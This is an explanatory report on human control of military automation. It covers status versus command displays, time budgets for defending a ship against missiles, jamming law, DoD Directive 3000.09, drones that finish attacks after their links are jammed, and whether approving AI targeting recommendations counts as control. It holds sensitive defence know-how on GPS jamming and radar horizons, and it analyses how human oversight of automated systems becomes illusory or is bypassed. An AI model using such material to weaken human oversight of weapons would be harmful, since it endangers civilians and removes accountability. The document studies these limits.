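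Hew found that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had explained acquiring and analysing information in their model only through loose analogies, so he distinguished *measurements* from *tracks*. A measurement records what a sensor registered at one place and time, such as the brightness of a pixel. A track attributes a property to an object over a period, such as "this vehicle is moving north". Hew needed the distinction to work out how fast communications must be, but it also suits the test better than the original one. People who receive only tracks have to accept that the object exists and is of the kind described, because they lack the measurements from which they could form their own view.

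His examples from fire support show how much this can matter. A soldier on the ground who calls in an aircraft may see the target directly and also receive the aircraft's video, and can compare the two views if the pilot seems to have picked the wrong building. The crew of a ship that relies only on a drone's camera can interpret the video for themselves but cannot see anything outside the frame.

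Independent views also need bandwidth. A spoken correction to artillery, such as "Drop 200", takes very few bits. Hew estimates that tracks can need several orders of magnitude more, and video many more again. If an opponent jams the radio link, the crew is therefore likely to lose the video first and be left with symbols on a map when they have most reason to doubt them.

### Status displays against recommendations

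Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on a related choice between two kinds of display. A *status display* shows what a system has found, while a *command display* shows the operator what to do. The researchers make the system wrong some of the time and measure how much each display harms performance.

In an aircraft identification task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants status information, a recommendation, or both. All three kinds of help were about equally useful when accurate. When the help was wrong, performance fell least among participants who had only status information.

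*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

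Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to military decision support. Participants paired enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them, using either organised status information or one of three forms of recommendation. They decided faster with correct help of any kind than when working by hand. When the system was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if they came as recommendations than as status information. When it was wrong more often, faulty status information also reduced accuracy. The advantage of status information was therefore clearest when the system was reliable.

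A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar trade-off. More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. The rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.51 and −0.34. Both were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of those six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

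Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis's selection of experiments was reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. A ship's operations room, with several displays and a crew who talk to one another, is much more complex than most laboratory tasks. This is a good reason to distrust the exact sizes of the effects, but a weaker reason to distrust their direction, because professional pilots and participants in simulated targeting showed much the same pattern.

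A plausible explanation is that people who must choose an action have to think about the situation, so they are better prepared when the machine fails. People who only have to agree can skip this thinking. Automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, may add to the effect.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, both with and without recommendations. Some also received extra information about the options. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate overall, but left participants less able to judge the system's information. Participants examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, yet it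 improved their decisions only when they had one. These results complicate the older advice to show more data instead of recommendations, since they suggest that doing so can make people more careful without making them right more often.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. They told some participants beforehand which features of the situation an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more and did better. The result is consistent with Sarter and Schroeder, because following more advice helps when most of the advice is good. But it shows that researchers cannot treat "recommendation" as a single condition, because the effect of a recommendation depends heavily on what people know about its basis.

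All this research provides much less evidence about operators who have only a display than about those who have other cues, a limitation that matters for the jammer case. Sarter and Schroeder's unaided pilots could still fly the approaches, so the cockpit and the aircraft's behaviour must have given them cues. Pilots with a faulty status display had the same cues. By the test above, both displays assisted, and the experiment compared two ways of assisting.

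### The argument from shared inputs

Some critics of military decision support worry mainly about that operator. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece from Stanford FSI, argues that people can plausibly oversee a machine if they keep their own sources of information, but that the oversight "might be illusory" if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. On this view, a false picture of the battlefield is worse than a bad recommendation, because officers rely on the picture to judge which recommendations to reject.

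An essay in E-International Relations (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a decision as the output of a process. American planners identify *decision points*, moments in an operation when they expect the commander to choose, and usually list the possible courses of action in advance. During the operation, the staff watch for events that meet the criteria for each option. Software that reports whether events have met these criteria influences the choice before the commander makes it.

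Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) support this with an analysis of how naval commanding officers and their tactical action officers made decisions. In 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, the officers were trying to match events to ones they had experienced before. 94% of the time, they chose a response by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement, and they rarely worked out a new plan. Because such officers' response follows quickly from the picture of the situation, leaving the choice to a person gives limited protection if that picture is false.

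A false picture can also go unnoticed. In a UK government concept note on human-machine decisions, Walker and Smeddle (2024) warn that good data can still mislead people who do not realise that something is missing, perhaps because an opponent has hidden it. They also describe altered inputs that could make a classifier label an enemy weapon as a harmless object. Someone may question a bad recommendation because it appears on the screen, but software that labels a missile launcher as a lorry gives them no alert or recommendation to question.

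The argument goes too far, however, if "the same inputs" means the same raw data. Two doctors can disagree about the same X-ray, and their disagreement is informative. In the target case, an officer who sees the video frame can notice that the "rocket launcher" is a crane. The officer cannot expect to spot a convincing inflatable decoy, because it looks like a launcher to people too. That takes a second source, such as a heat sensor or a scout. An officer who sees only the label can object only if a launcher would be implausible in that place. The case for calling oversight illusory is therefore strongest when people depend on the machine's conclusions as well as its data.

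### Which conditions favour which conclusion

The two sides are mostly describing different failures, so both can be right. Suppose a system misidentifies 10% of emitters and recommends the wrong response to every one of those. Suppose its rules also choose the wrong response for 5% of the emitters it identifies correctly. Its recommendations are then wrong 14.5% of the time, with 10% coming from misidentification and another 4.5% from the rules.

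Next, suppose that operators have independent evidence. With a status display, they catch half of the errors and respond correctly once they know what an emitter is. With a command display, they catch only a fifth of the wrong recommendations. The status display then leads to a wrong response in 5% of cases and the command display in 11.6%, as the human-factors research would suggest. If the operators lose their independent evidence and catch nothing, the figures rise to 10% and 14.5%. The status display is still better, but its error rate has doubled. That increase of 5 percentage points is almost as large as the 6.6-point increase from replacing the status display with commands while operators still had the evidence.

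The assumption that operators respond correctly is optimistic, because people under pressure can choose badly or too late. Recommendations that are wrong 14.5% of the time may still be better than unaided choices, so the research gives little support to withholding them from a crew that has only seconds to react.

The human-factors conclusion is most convincing when operators have other evidence and some time to consider it, and the same picture could justify several responses. The critics' conclusion is most convincing when people cannot check the picture with their own senses, opponents are trying to deceive the sensors, and the response follows almost automatically from the picture. A ship under missile attack meets all three of the critics' conditions. Deception is also much more common in electronic warfare than in an icing simulator.

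In the target case, the effect of wording depends on how much time and evidence the reviewer has. A reviewer with an hour, the original video and a second sensor is in much the same position as the pilots in the icing experiment, and a command such as "strike" could do more harm than a neutral description. A reviewer with a minute and a score for the person under review is closer to the pilot using the radar warning receiver. Rewording the recommendation as a status report would change little for that reviewer, who would still know almost nothing beyond the score.

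### One emitter, three displays

Suppose the ship near the busy strait receives a signal that resembles two entries in its library: an anti-ship missile's radar and a merchant ship's navigation radar. The same software could present the result in three ways.

| Display | What the operator learns | What is missing | How the operator could discover an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile radar" | The best identification | The close alternative | By consulting another source, such as a lookout |
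| "72% match, next best 65%" | How well each of two entries fits the signal | How common each radar is in the area; anything outside the library | By consulting another source, with the narrow margin as a reason to do so |
| "Jam now" | A proposed action | The identification, the doubt about it and the costs of being wrong | By consulting another source, without knowing what to check |

The label "hostile radar" combines a claim about the type of radar with a claim that it is hostile. Matching a signal to a library can identify the type, but it cannot show who is operating the radar or what they intend. Someone decided earlier to count this type as hostile. A status display has the advantage of leaving the operator free to choose a response, but this label gives no hint that another type matched the signal almost as well.

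The display with two scores gives that hint, but it is easy to misread. The scores measure how well each entry fits. They add up to 137%, so they can't be the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities. To estimate the chance of a missile, the captain also needs to know how common each source is. Suppose nine out of ten such signals in the strait come from merchant ships. If the scores are proportional to how likely each radar is to produce the signal, the evidence favours the missile by 72:65, or about 1.1:1. The odds of a missile then rise only slightly, from 1:9 to about 1.1:9, which is a probability of 11%. In open sea during an attack, where the starting odds might be 9:1 in favour of a missile, the same display would imply a probability of 91%.

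The captain may know better than the software where the ship is and what to expect there, which is a good reason to show the scores. But experiments on this kind of display, none of them about jammers, give mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI model's two best answers to 122 low-confidence questions. This raised their accuracy on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had answered wrongly. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the model's confidence made people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions, but information comparing the options did not reliably help. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* finds that military decision-support systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty.

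The two scores also reflect only the uncertainty about which library entry matches the signal. An unrecorded radar, or a transmitter imitating the missile, could produce the same 72%. In those cases, the more detailed display is no better than one that reads "hostile radar", and its precise numbers may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

"Jam now" adds a judgment about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that failing to jam a real missile would be 100 times as bad as jamming a merchant ship. Jamming is then the better choice whenever the probability of a missile is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. At 11% the captain should jam, even though the emitter is probably a merchant ship. In fog, a merchant ship that lost its radar could collide with another vessel, so the ratio might be only 5 to 1. The threshold would then be 1 in 6, or about 17%, and at 11% the captain should not jam.

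"Jam now" can therefore be good advice even when the radar is probably not hostile, and bad advice even when the software has identified the radar as well as it can. The recommendation also depends on an assumption, chosen by someone before the voyage, about how harmful it is to miss a threat compared with jamming needlessly. An operator who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether that person allowed for fog. Showing the scores and the assumption beside it would let the captain correct for this. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* gives some support for showing both, since it found that extra information helped only alongside a recommendation. However, its participants were choosing vehicles for missions, and a captain facing a missile might not have time to read the extra information.

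## How can people control electronic warfare that reacts faster than they do?

A ship's crew has a minute or two at most to deal with a sea-skimming missile, and the ship's jammer has a fraction of a second to respond to each of the missile's signals. People can make some decisions during the attack, but they have to make the rest beforehand or leave them to the jammer's default settings.

### The time budget

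The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. Radar reaches a little beyond the visible horizon because the atmosphere bends radio waves downwards. Engineers estimate the distance in kilometres at which a missile comes into a radar's view as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, this is about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 m/s covers it in 31 seconds.

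The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding what to do, because the defences also need time to work. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm that it is tracking a real object, an officer needs 15 seconds to judge what the object is, and giving and carrying out the order takes another 5 seconds. That leaves the defences 62 seconds to work against the slower missile and less than a second against the faster one.

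The jammer may have even less time, because it responds to the missile's own radar, which the attacker can leave off until late in the flight. If the missile switches on its radar 10 km away, the jammer has 33 seconds at the lower speed and 11 at the higher. If the radar sends 2,000 pulses a second, they arrive half a millisecond apart, and about 500 arrive in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react to a simple signal. Haigh puts decisions in cognitive radio systems at "milliseconds or faster" and counts more than 1,000 adjustable settings on each transceiver, so no operator could approve the adjustments one by one.

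The table sorts some typical decisions by whether they fit. The times are rough illustrations.

| Decision | Time needed | Missile at 300 m/s (92 s) | Missile at 900 m/s (31 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test a library entry | Days | No | No |
| Search reference books for an unknown signal | Minutes | No | No |
| Ask another ship about the contact | 30 seconds | Yes | Only by using up all the time |
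| Switch the jammer to automatic | 5 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Release one prepared response | 5 seconds | Yes | Yes, for a few missiles at most |
| Stop a transmission | 5 seconds | Yes, after it has begun | Yes, after it has begun |
| Answer each radar pulse | Under a millisecond | No | No |

A person can have time to decide whether to fire. In 1988 a Silkworm anti-ship missile approached a convoy that American warships were escorting. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that one commander said he came within a minute or so of launching an anti-aircraft missile at it. He held his fire, and the crew had set the ship's gun to shoot automatically if the missile came close.

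The gun had to be automatic because the last stage is so short. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times diagram, places most jamming and decoys within 2 miles of the ship and the gun at 1 mile. A missile flies the last mile in about 5 seconds at 300 m/s and in under 2 seconds at 900 m/s.

Crews can also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would detect the same missile about 235 km away, which gives the crew 13 minutes at the lower speed and more than 4 at the higher. That is enough time to question another ship or check a list of expected flights. Earlier warning may therefore give crews more control than a faster way to approve each response.

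### Limits that people set before activation

The emitter library is the most detailed of the limits people set in advance. In the United States, intelligence agencies collect measurements of foreign radars, and specialist reprogramming units turn the measurements into library files, test the files and release them to ships and aircraft. The people who approve the entries therefore decide, often long before a mission, which radars a jammer will treat as hostile and how it will respond to them.

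Their work can fail when an entry fits a civilian radar almost as well as a hostile one, as in the busy strait. It can also fail when the library has no entry for a radar mode because the opponent kept it secret for wartime. Haigh treats such surprises as normal in the radio spectrum.

Someone must therefore decide whether the jammer should ignore a signal it cannot identify, alert the operator, or jam the signal with a general-purpose technique. Ignoring unknown signals protects merchant ships in a strait, but jamming those signals protects the warship in open sea, so a single setting will probably be wrong for part of the voyage.

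The captain can also limit the jammer by choosing its operating mode. Sometimes only a rule keeps a machine in the more cautious mode. Tan notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". Commanders can relax such a rule in seconds, which is useful when a raid begins, but the crew may forget to restore it afterwards.

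Another control is a list of frequencies that the jammer must avoid. US joint doctrine sorts these into three groups. *Taboo* frequencies, such as international distress channels, are too important for friendly forces ever to jam deliberately. *Protected* frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation. *Guarded* frequencies are enemy frequencies that intelligence staff are listening to, and jamming them would cut off that information. Engineers can build the list into the software so that the jammer will not transmit on a forbidden frequency.

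The list controls which frequencies the jammer targets, but a powerful transmission across a wide band can still interfere with services on neighbouring frequencies, according to the Lieber Institute article. The list also covers only the users its compilers know about.

Limits on place and time have a similar weakness, because radio waves cross a boundary on a map that would work well for a grenade. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.

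Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because its signals are weak. A GPS signal reaches the ground with roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. With a clear path and simple antennas, a 10-watt jammer 100 km away would deliver about 1,600 times as much power on the same frequency, which may be enough to stop an ordinary civilian receiver from picking up GPS. The horizon shields boats at that distance from a jammer near sea level, but not aircraft. By the formula above, an aircraft at 10,000 m is in view of the jammer from more than 400 km away. A planner who wants to confine GPS jamming to a small area must therefore limit the jammer's power and direction as well as its position.

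People need enough time to set all these limits well, and the Pentagon is trying to shorten that time for counter-drone systems, many of which work by jamming. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews within 10 days and faster approval of spectrum use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also supported software that automatically coordinates and approves frequencies, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

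The Pentagon said that the memo leaves the rules for operating these systems unchanged. But if people exercise most of their control over a fast jammer before they switch it on, a shorter approval process can still reduce that control. Some of the memo's changes could help, such as giving each approval step a responsible owner and reusing another service's test results. Reuse can save time without reducing scrutiny, but only if the earlier test covered similar surroundings, since a jammer that proved harmless in a desert may cause harm beside an airport.

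### Intervening while the jammer runs

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on trust in how the machine performs. A tested library gives the captain indirect control. Direct control depends on what the operator can notice and change during the engagement.

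Control starts with monitoring, but the crew cannot see much of what matters from the ship. The display can show which emitter the jammer is acting against, but not that a fishing boat ten miles away has lost its satellite position. Success is also hard to confirm, because a missile that turns away may have lost the ship or may have been flying towards another target from the start. A cognitive jammer checks only its effect on the enemy's radar, so it does not detect harm to bystanders unless engineers add sensors or reports for that purpose.

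Changing the mode is useful mainly between attacks. If a captain switches from automatic to semi-automatic as four missiles approach, and each approval takes five seconds, the approvals alone take 20 of the 31 seconds available against fast missiles. The captain would do better to stay in automatic mode and narrow what it covers, for example by restricting jamming to one sector of the horizon. This is easier if the crew has prepared the restriction as a single command.

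As a last resort, people can order an electronic attack to stop. American forces use the code words "cease buzzer" for this. The order has to start with someone who knows about the harm, such as an air traffic controller whose aircraft are reporting navigation failures, and it may pass through several headquarters before it reaches the jammer. The jamming may also interfere with the radio that carries the order.

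Stopping the jamming can also endanger the ship, because the missile may find it again. A fast missile flies 4.5 km in the five seconds that a crew needs to carry out the order. The order to stop is therefore most useful against jamming that lasts for hours, such as a broad GPS-jamming barrier around a base. It does little about a short burst aimed at one missile, which may end before anyone learns that it was a mistake.

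A jammer that learns during the mission weakens both direct and indirect control. An operator who has watched it handle one radar cannot assume that it will treat the next one the same way, and tests done before the voyage do not cover what it has learned since. Haigh wants such systems to learn from a single observation, but then one misleading observation could also change how the jammer behaves. An opponent might mislead it by switching off a radar whenever the ship tries an ineffective technique, so that the jammer learns to rely on that technique.

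Engineers can contain the problem by letting the learning part of a jammer choose the technique while a separate program that never changes blocks forbidden frequencies, areas and power levels. The jammer could still choose badly, but the captain could rely on those limits. Wood defends control set in advance but excludes weapons that learn in the field, and a fixed barrier would address part of his concern.

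### What a mistaken response can do

Jamming usually destroys nothing directly, but it can cause harm when people and machines lose a signal they rely on. The Lieber Institute article cites reports that Russian electronic warfare during the invasion of Ukraine disrupted GPS across the Baltic region and affected hundreds of civilian aircraft. Aircraft have other ways to navigate, but the disruption removed one layer of safety for people far from the fighting. The article also considers a force that jams a wide area on the assumption that modern ships and airliners carry inertial navigation. Whoever assumes this is putting older or poorly equipped craft at risk.

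Medical services are harder to protect in the spectrum than on the ground. A hospital has a recognisable building and marked vehicles, but its radio signals are of the ordinary kind and do not necessarily have their own frequency. The ICRC holds that the duty to respect medical units forbids intentionally disrupting their medical communications. One objection, raised in the Lieber Institute article, is that forces often cannot tell medical traffic from other traffic in a conflict zone.

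The objection is fair if the hospital's signals are unknown, but weaker if a planner could have asked the hospital for its frequencies and put them on the list. But a hospital that discloses its frequencies also tells a hostile force what to jam, so asking for them requires some trust between the parties.

Jamming can also make a drone lose satellite navigation, drift off course and crash into whatever lies below. If jamming diverts eight attack drones and they fall at random over an area where housing covers 15% of the ground, an average of 1.2 drones will hit housing. Over farmland where housing covers 2%, the average is 0.16. An operator with half a minute cannot do this calculation, but a planner can do it days ahead and allow automatic jamming on one approach to a base but not another.

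Finally, one automatic system can trigger another. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri. Flares and chaff confused the missile, which passed close behind the ship before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, in automatic mode. The gun locked on to Missouri's chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the battleship from two to three miles away but injured nobody, according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*.

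Published accounts differ on when this happened. Military Wiki places it during the Silkworm attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm later that day, and reports that Jarrett did not fire at the Silkworm because it was out of the gun's range. The Navy's short account of the attack does not mention Jarrett. In both secondary accounts, the gun fired at decoys while in automatic mode, but neither account is an official investigation.

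On these accounts, the accident could have happened without either ship's equipment malfunctioning. Missouri's chaff was designed to look like a target, and Jarrett's gun fired at it. The problem came from using the two together, so testing each alone might not have revealed it. A rule that kept the gun from firing toward a friendly ship could have prevented the hits. The crews would have had to agree on it beforehand, because the gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or about 50 in the second it takes to shout a warning.

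### When does jamming count as an attack?

Lawyers agree that most radio jamming is not an attack and that jamming intended to make aircraft collide is one. They disagree about jamming that causes foreseeable but unintended physical harm. The legal researcher Maxime Nijs examines an imagined case of this in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). State Beta sends GPS-guided drones against State Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams GPS over a broad area, and one drone veers into a block of flats and kills civilians.

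Nijs argues that Alpha has carried out an attack. The law defines an attack as violence against the adversary, and many lawyers take this to include any operation reasonably expected to injure someone or damage something. Alpha expected at least some drones to crash. It did not need to touch them physically or choose where they fell for the operation to count as an attack.

William Boothby takes the opposite view of what he calls *parrying*, interfering with an incoming weapon so that it misses. He developed the idea for cyber operations, and Nijs applies it to jamming. Boothby attributes the violence to the side that launched the weapon, since the defender only turns it away from its target and does not direct it at anyone. If Alpha had instead fed the drones false positions to steer them to a place it had chosen, Boothby too would consider this a different kind of act.

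Nijs has the better argument from the definition, since Alpha expects the drones themselves to be destroyed, which is damage to the adversary's property. Boothby's position reflects a sensible moral distinction between starting violence and deflecting it, but that doesn't settle how much care the defender owes to the people in the flats. That depends largely on the answer to the legal question.

If the jamming is not an attack, Alpha must take constant care to spare civilians and take precautions against the effects of military operations, which are fairly loose duties. If it is an attack, Alpha must also refrain from jamming when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It must consider other defences, such as guns or directed-energy weapons, if they are available and would harm fewer civilians. Nijs does not think Alpha deliberately attacked the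 flats, because its targets were the drones. Alpha must still consider that the drones may have a second means of navigation that makes the jamming useless, because a less certain benefit justifies less civilian harm.

Applied to an automatic jammer, Nijs's reading means that someone has to compare civilian harm with military advantage before switching on automatic mode, because nobody can do so in the time between detecting a drone and jamming it. They have to make the comparison for each area and type of threat, and reconsider it if the circumstances change. A jammer on a ship in open water would usually pass this test easily, but one on a city roof might not.

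Beta should also take account of jamming it knows about when it estimates what its attack will achieve, and it may have to fit its drones with backup navigation where feasible. According to Nijs, however, Beta need not count civilian harm from Alpha's jamming, just as it need not count harm from debris if Alpha shoots the drones down. This makes the defender responsible for casualties that would not have occurred without the attack, which is probably why Boothby's view remains attractive.

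### How Directive 3000.09 treats electronic attack

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to lethal and non-lethal force, and to kinetic and non-kinetic force. It can therefore cover an autonomous weapon that jams, whether or not jamming legally counts as an attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several categories from this review, including autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of this category. The 2023 version keeps the category but omits the example.

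A ship's jammer could also qualify under the exemption for defending crewed platforms against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but that exemption requires an operator to supervise the weapon. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force has no such requirement, so a jammer could avoid senior review even if nobody on board were watching it.

Exempt systems must still meet the directive's general requirements on testing, displays and human judgment. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why a system qualifies for the exemption. The exemption removes only the need for approval by three senior officials. This is reasonable for a device that fills a missile's radar with noise, because requiring that approval for every such device could delay protection that sailors need.

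The exemption depends on how a force *intends* to use the weapon. This is a problem because a jammer intended to disable drones applies non-lethal force to equipment, even if the drones foreseeably fall on flats. Nijs would call that use an attack, with all the duties that follow, but the jammer could still qualify for the lighter review. Under a rule based on foreseeable effects, senior officials would have to review a jammer for use over a city, while the same jammer for use at sea could go through the ordinary process.

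The directive also has a gap for jammers that learn. It requires a new senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms or expected surroundings change substantially. A jammer that was exempt from the first review would also be exempt from the second if its use stayed within the exempt category, however much it had learned in the meantime. The services would still have to test changes to it, which is hard to do for changes that happen during a mission.

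These clauses may soon change. The presidential memorandum that ordered an update also requires annual reviews of the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Annual review could help with electronic warfare, where threats change quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the limits.

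### How jamming removes control over other weapons

Jamming can also stop people from controlling their own machines. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers by radio. As the drone approaches its target, it gets farther from the pilot and closer to any jammer protecting the target. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 500 m from a jammer of equal power, the jamming reaches it about 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot would have the clearest view of the target and the best reason to call off the attack.

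An armed force can respond to jamming by protecting the link, by accepting that the drone will abort, or by letting software finish the attack. By 2025, both sides in Ukraine were using drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and drones whose software keeps following a target after the pilot has marked it. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Software avoids those problems because the drone flies the final stretch without the pilot.

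The farther a drone is from its target when the link fails, the more control the pilot gives up. If the pilot marks a vehicle 500 m away and the link then fails, a drone flying at 25 m/s takes 20 seconds to reach it, and nobody can call off the attack during that time. This resembles firing a missile that cannot be recalled, since a person has still chosen the target. If jamming cuts the link 5 km out, the drone flies without control for 200 seconds, and the pilot may never have seen the target. In that case, software that only follows a marked vehicle is useless, and the drone must abort or search for a target by itself. If it searches, it becomes an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

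The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot stay within its intended limits must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. If jamming has cut off the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement. Such a rule is clear, but it lets an opponent stop attacks by jamming communications, so commanders have a strong incentive to relax it.

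Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times in autumn 2026. This gives each side a strong incentive to jam the other's drone links and to make its own drones less dependent on them. Articles of War reports that drones in the war are becoming more autonomous and that jamming is increasingly used against both drones and guided missiles. The casualty estimate does not show how many drones finished their attacks without an operator, and jamming does not make autonomy inevitable, because drones controlled through fibre-optic cable are also spreading.

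These effects can also harm the defender. Once drones no longer need a link to a pilot, a defender who wants to use electronic warfare has to interfere with their navigation or sensors instead of jamming the link. Wider GPS jamming again endangers aircraft and ships, as described above. It also gives drone makers a reason to replace satellite navigation with cameras and stored maps, which leaves people on both sides with fewer ways to stop a drone after launch.

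## When does approving a machine's recommendation count as control?

In the target case, no weapon fires until a person has approved the target, so people formally control every strike. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that such approval can be as empty as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They want the demand for meaningful human control to cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

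### What a reviewer must be able to do

Amoroso and colleagues start from the ICRC's 2021 position that people must be able to judge whether an autonomous weapon is confined to lawful targets, and to step in if it is not. A decision-support system fires nothing, so the main danger is that it gives people false beliefs. Amoroso and colleagues therefore propose that the people who decide must be in a position to do four things:

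1. assess whether what the system claims to have perceived is true;
2. form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations;
3. evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
4. filter the system's information and advice.

For a reviewer looking at the label "rocket launcher", control means being able to open the video, question why the vehicle is worth striking, find out who lives nearby, and take the vehicle off the target list.

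The condition requires that reviewers be able to assess the target, but not that they do so. A reviewer who has an hour and all the evidence, but approves without looking at it, is still "in a position to" assess the target. Amoroso and colleagues also want training that makes reviewers sceptical, so they presumably expect more than the condition requires.

It also sets no minimum for what reviewers must be able to check. A large system may combine too many sources for any officer to verify, so a strict reading would repeat the fault that Horowitz and Scharre found in the demand for full awareness of the target area. A more workable reading is that reviewers must be able to check the facts that make a strike lawful or unlawful, such as whether a building listed as a barracks is still one.

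All four abilities take time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is scarce by nature from time that commanders make scarce.

### Nuclear warning: does checking use up the time saved?

A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, officers must establish whether the attack is real, and a leader must decide how to respond. The major nuclear powers broadly agree that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have not ruled out using AI to detect launches. Supporters of using AI this way hope that faster detection would give leaders more time to decide.

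Amoroso and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Officers cannot tell from a good average accuracy whether the current alarm is correct. Researchers have shown that altered inputs can cause AI systems to make errors that no person would. Officers also often cannot see why the software reached its conclusion. They would therefore have to check each alarm, which could use up the time the software saved.

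The rarity of nuclear attacks strengthens the first reason. Suppose the software examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and reflections of sunlight, and classifies 99.9% of them correctly. It then raises one false alarm a year. If the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to 1, so any alarm an officer sees is almost certainly false, even though the software is very accurate.

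However, officers already have to verify warnings from older equipment, so only extra checking reduces the time the software saves. Suppose the older method takes 8 minutes to classify a possible launch and the software takes 2. If officers then check the result against a second sensor, as they would have done anyway, the leader gains 6 minutes. If they also spend 4 minutes working out why the software raised the alarm, the gain falls to 2. If that takes 10 minutes instead, the leader has 4 minutes less than with the older method.

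Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements, so they show only that the time saved may disappear. Their argument is most convincing when officers can check an alarm only by studying the software that raised it. It is weaker when a separate sensor, such as a ground radar, can confirm or contradict the alarm within the same few minutes.

Leaders could also keep all 6 minutes by skipping the extra check, but they would then be deliberating about an attack that might not be real. A state that strikes back because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack acts in what lawyers call *putative* self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake can justify the strike.

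### Gaza: time that commanders make scarce

Amoroso and colleagues take their second scenario from investigations that the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. The investigations describe three systems that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after Hamas massacred civilians in Israel on 7 October 2023. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy tracks those people and alerts the army when they enter their homes.

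People often combine three figures from this reporting, although they do not all describe the same thing.

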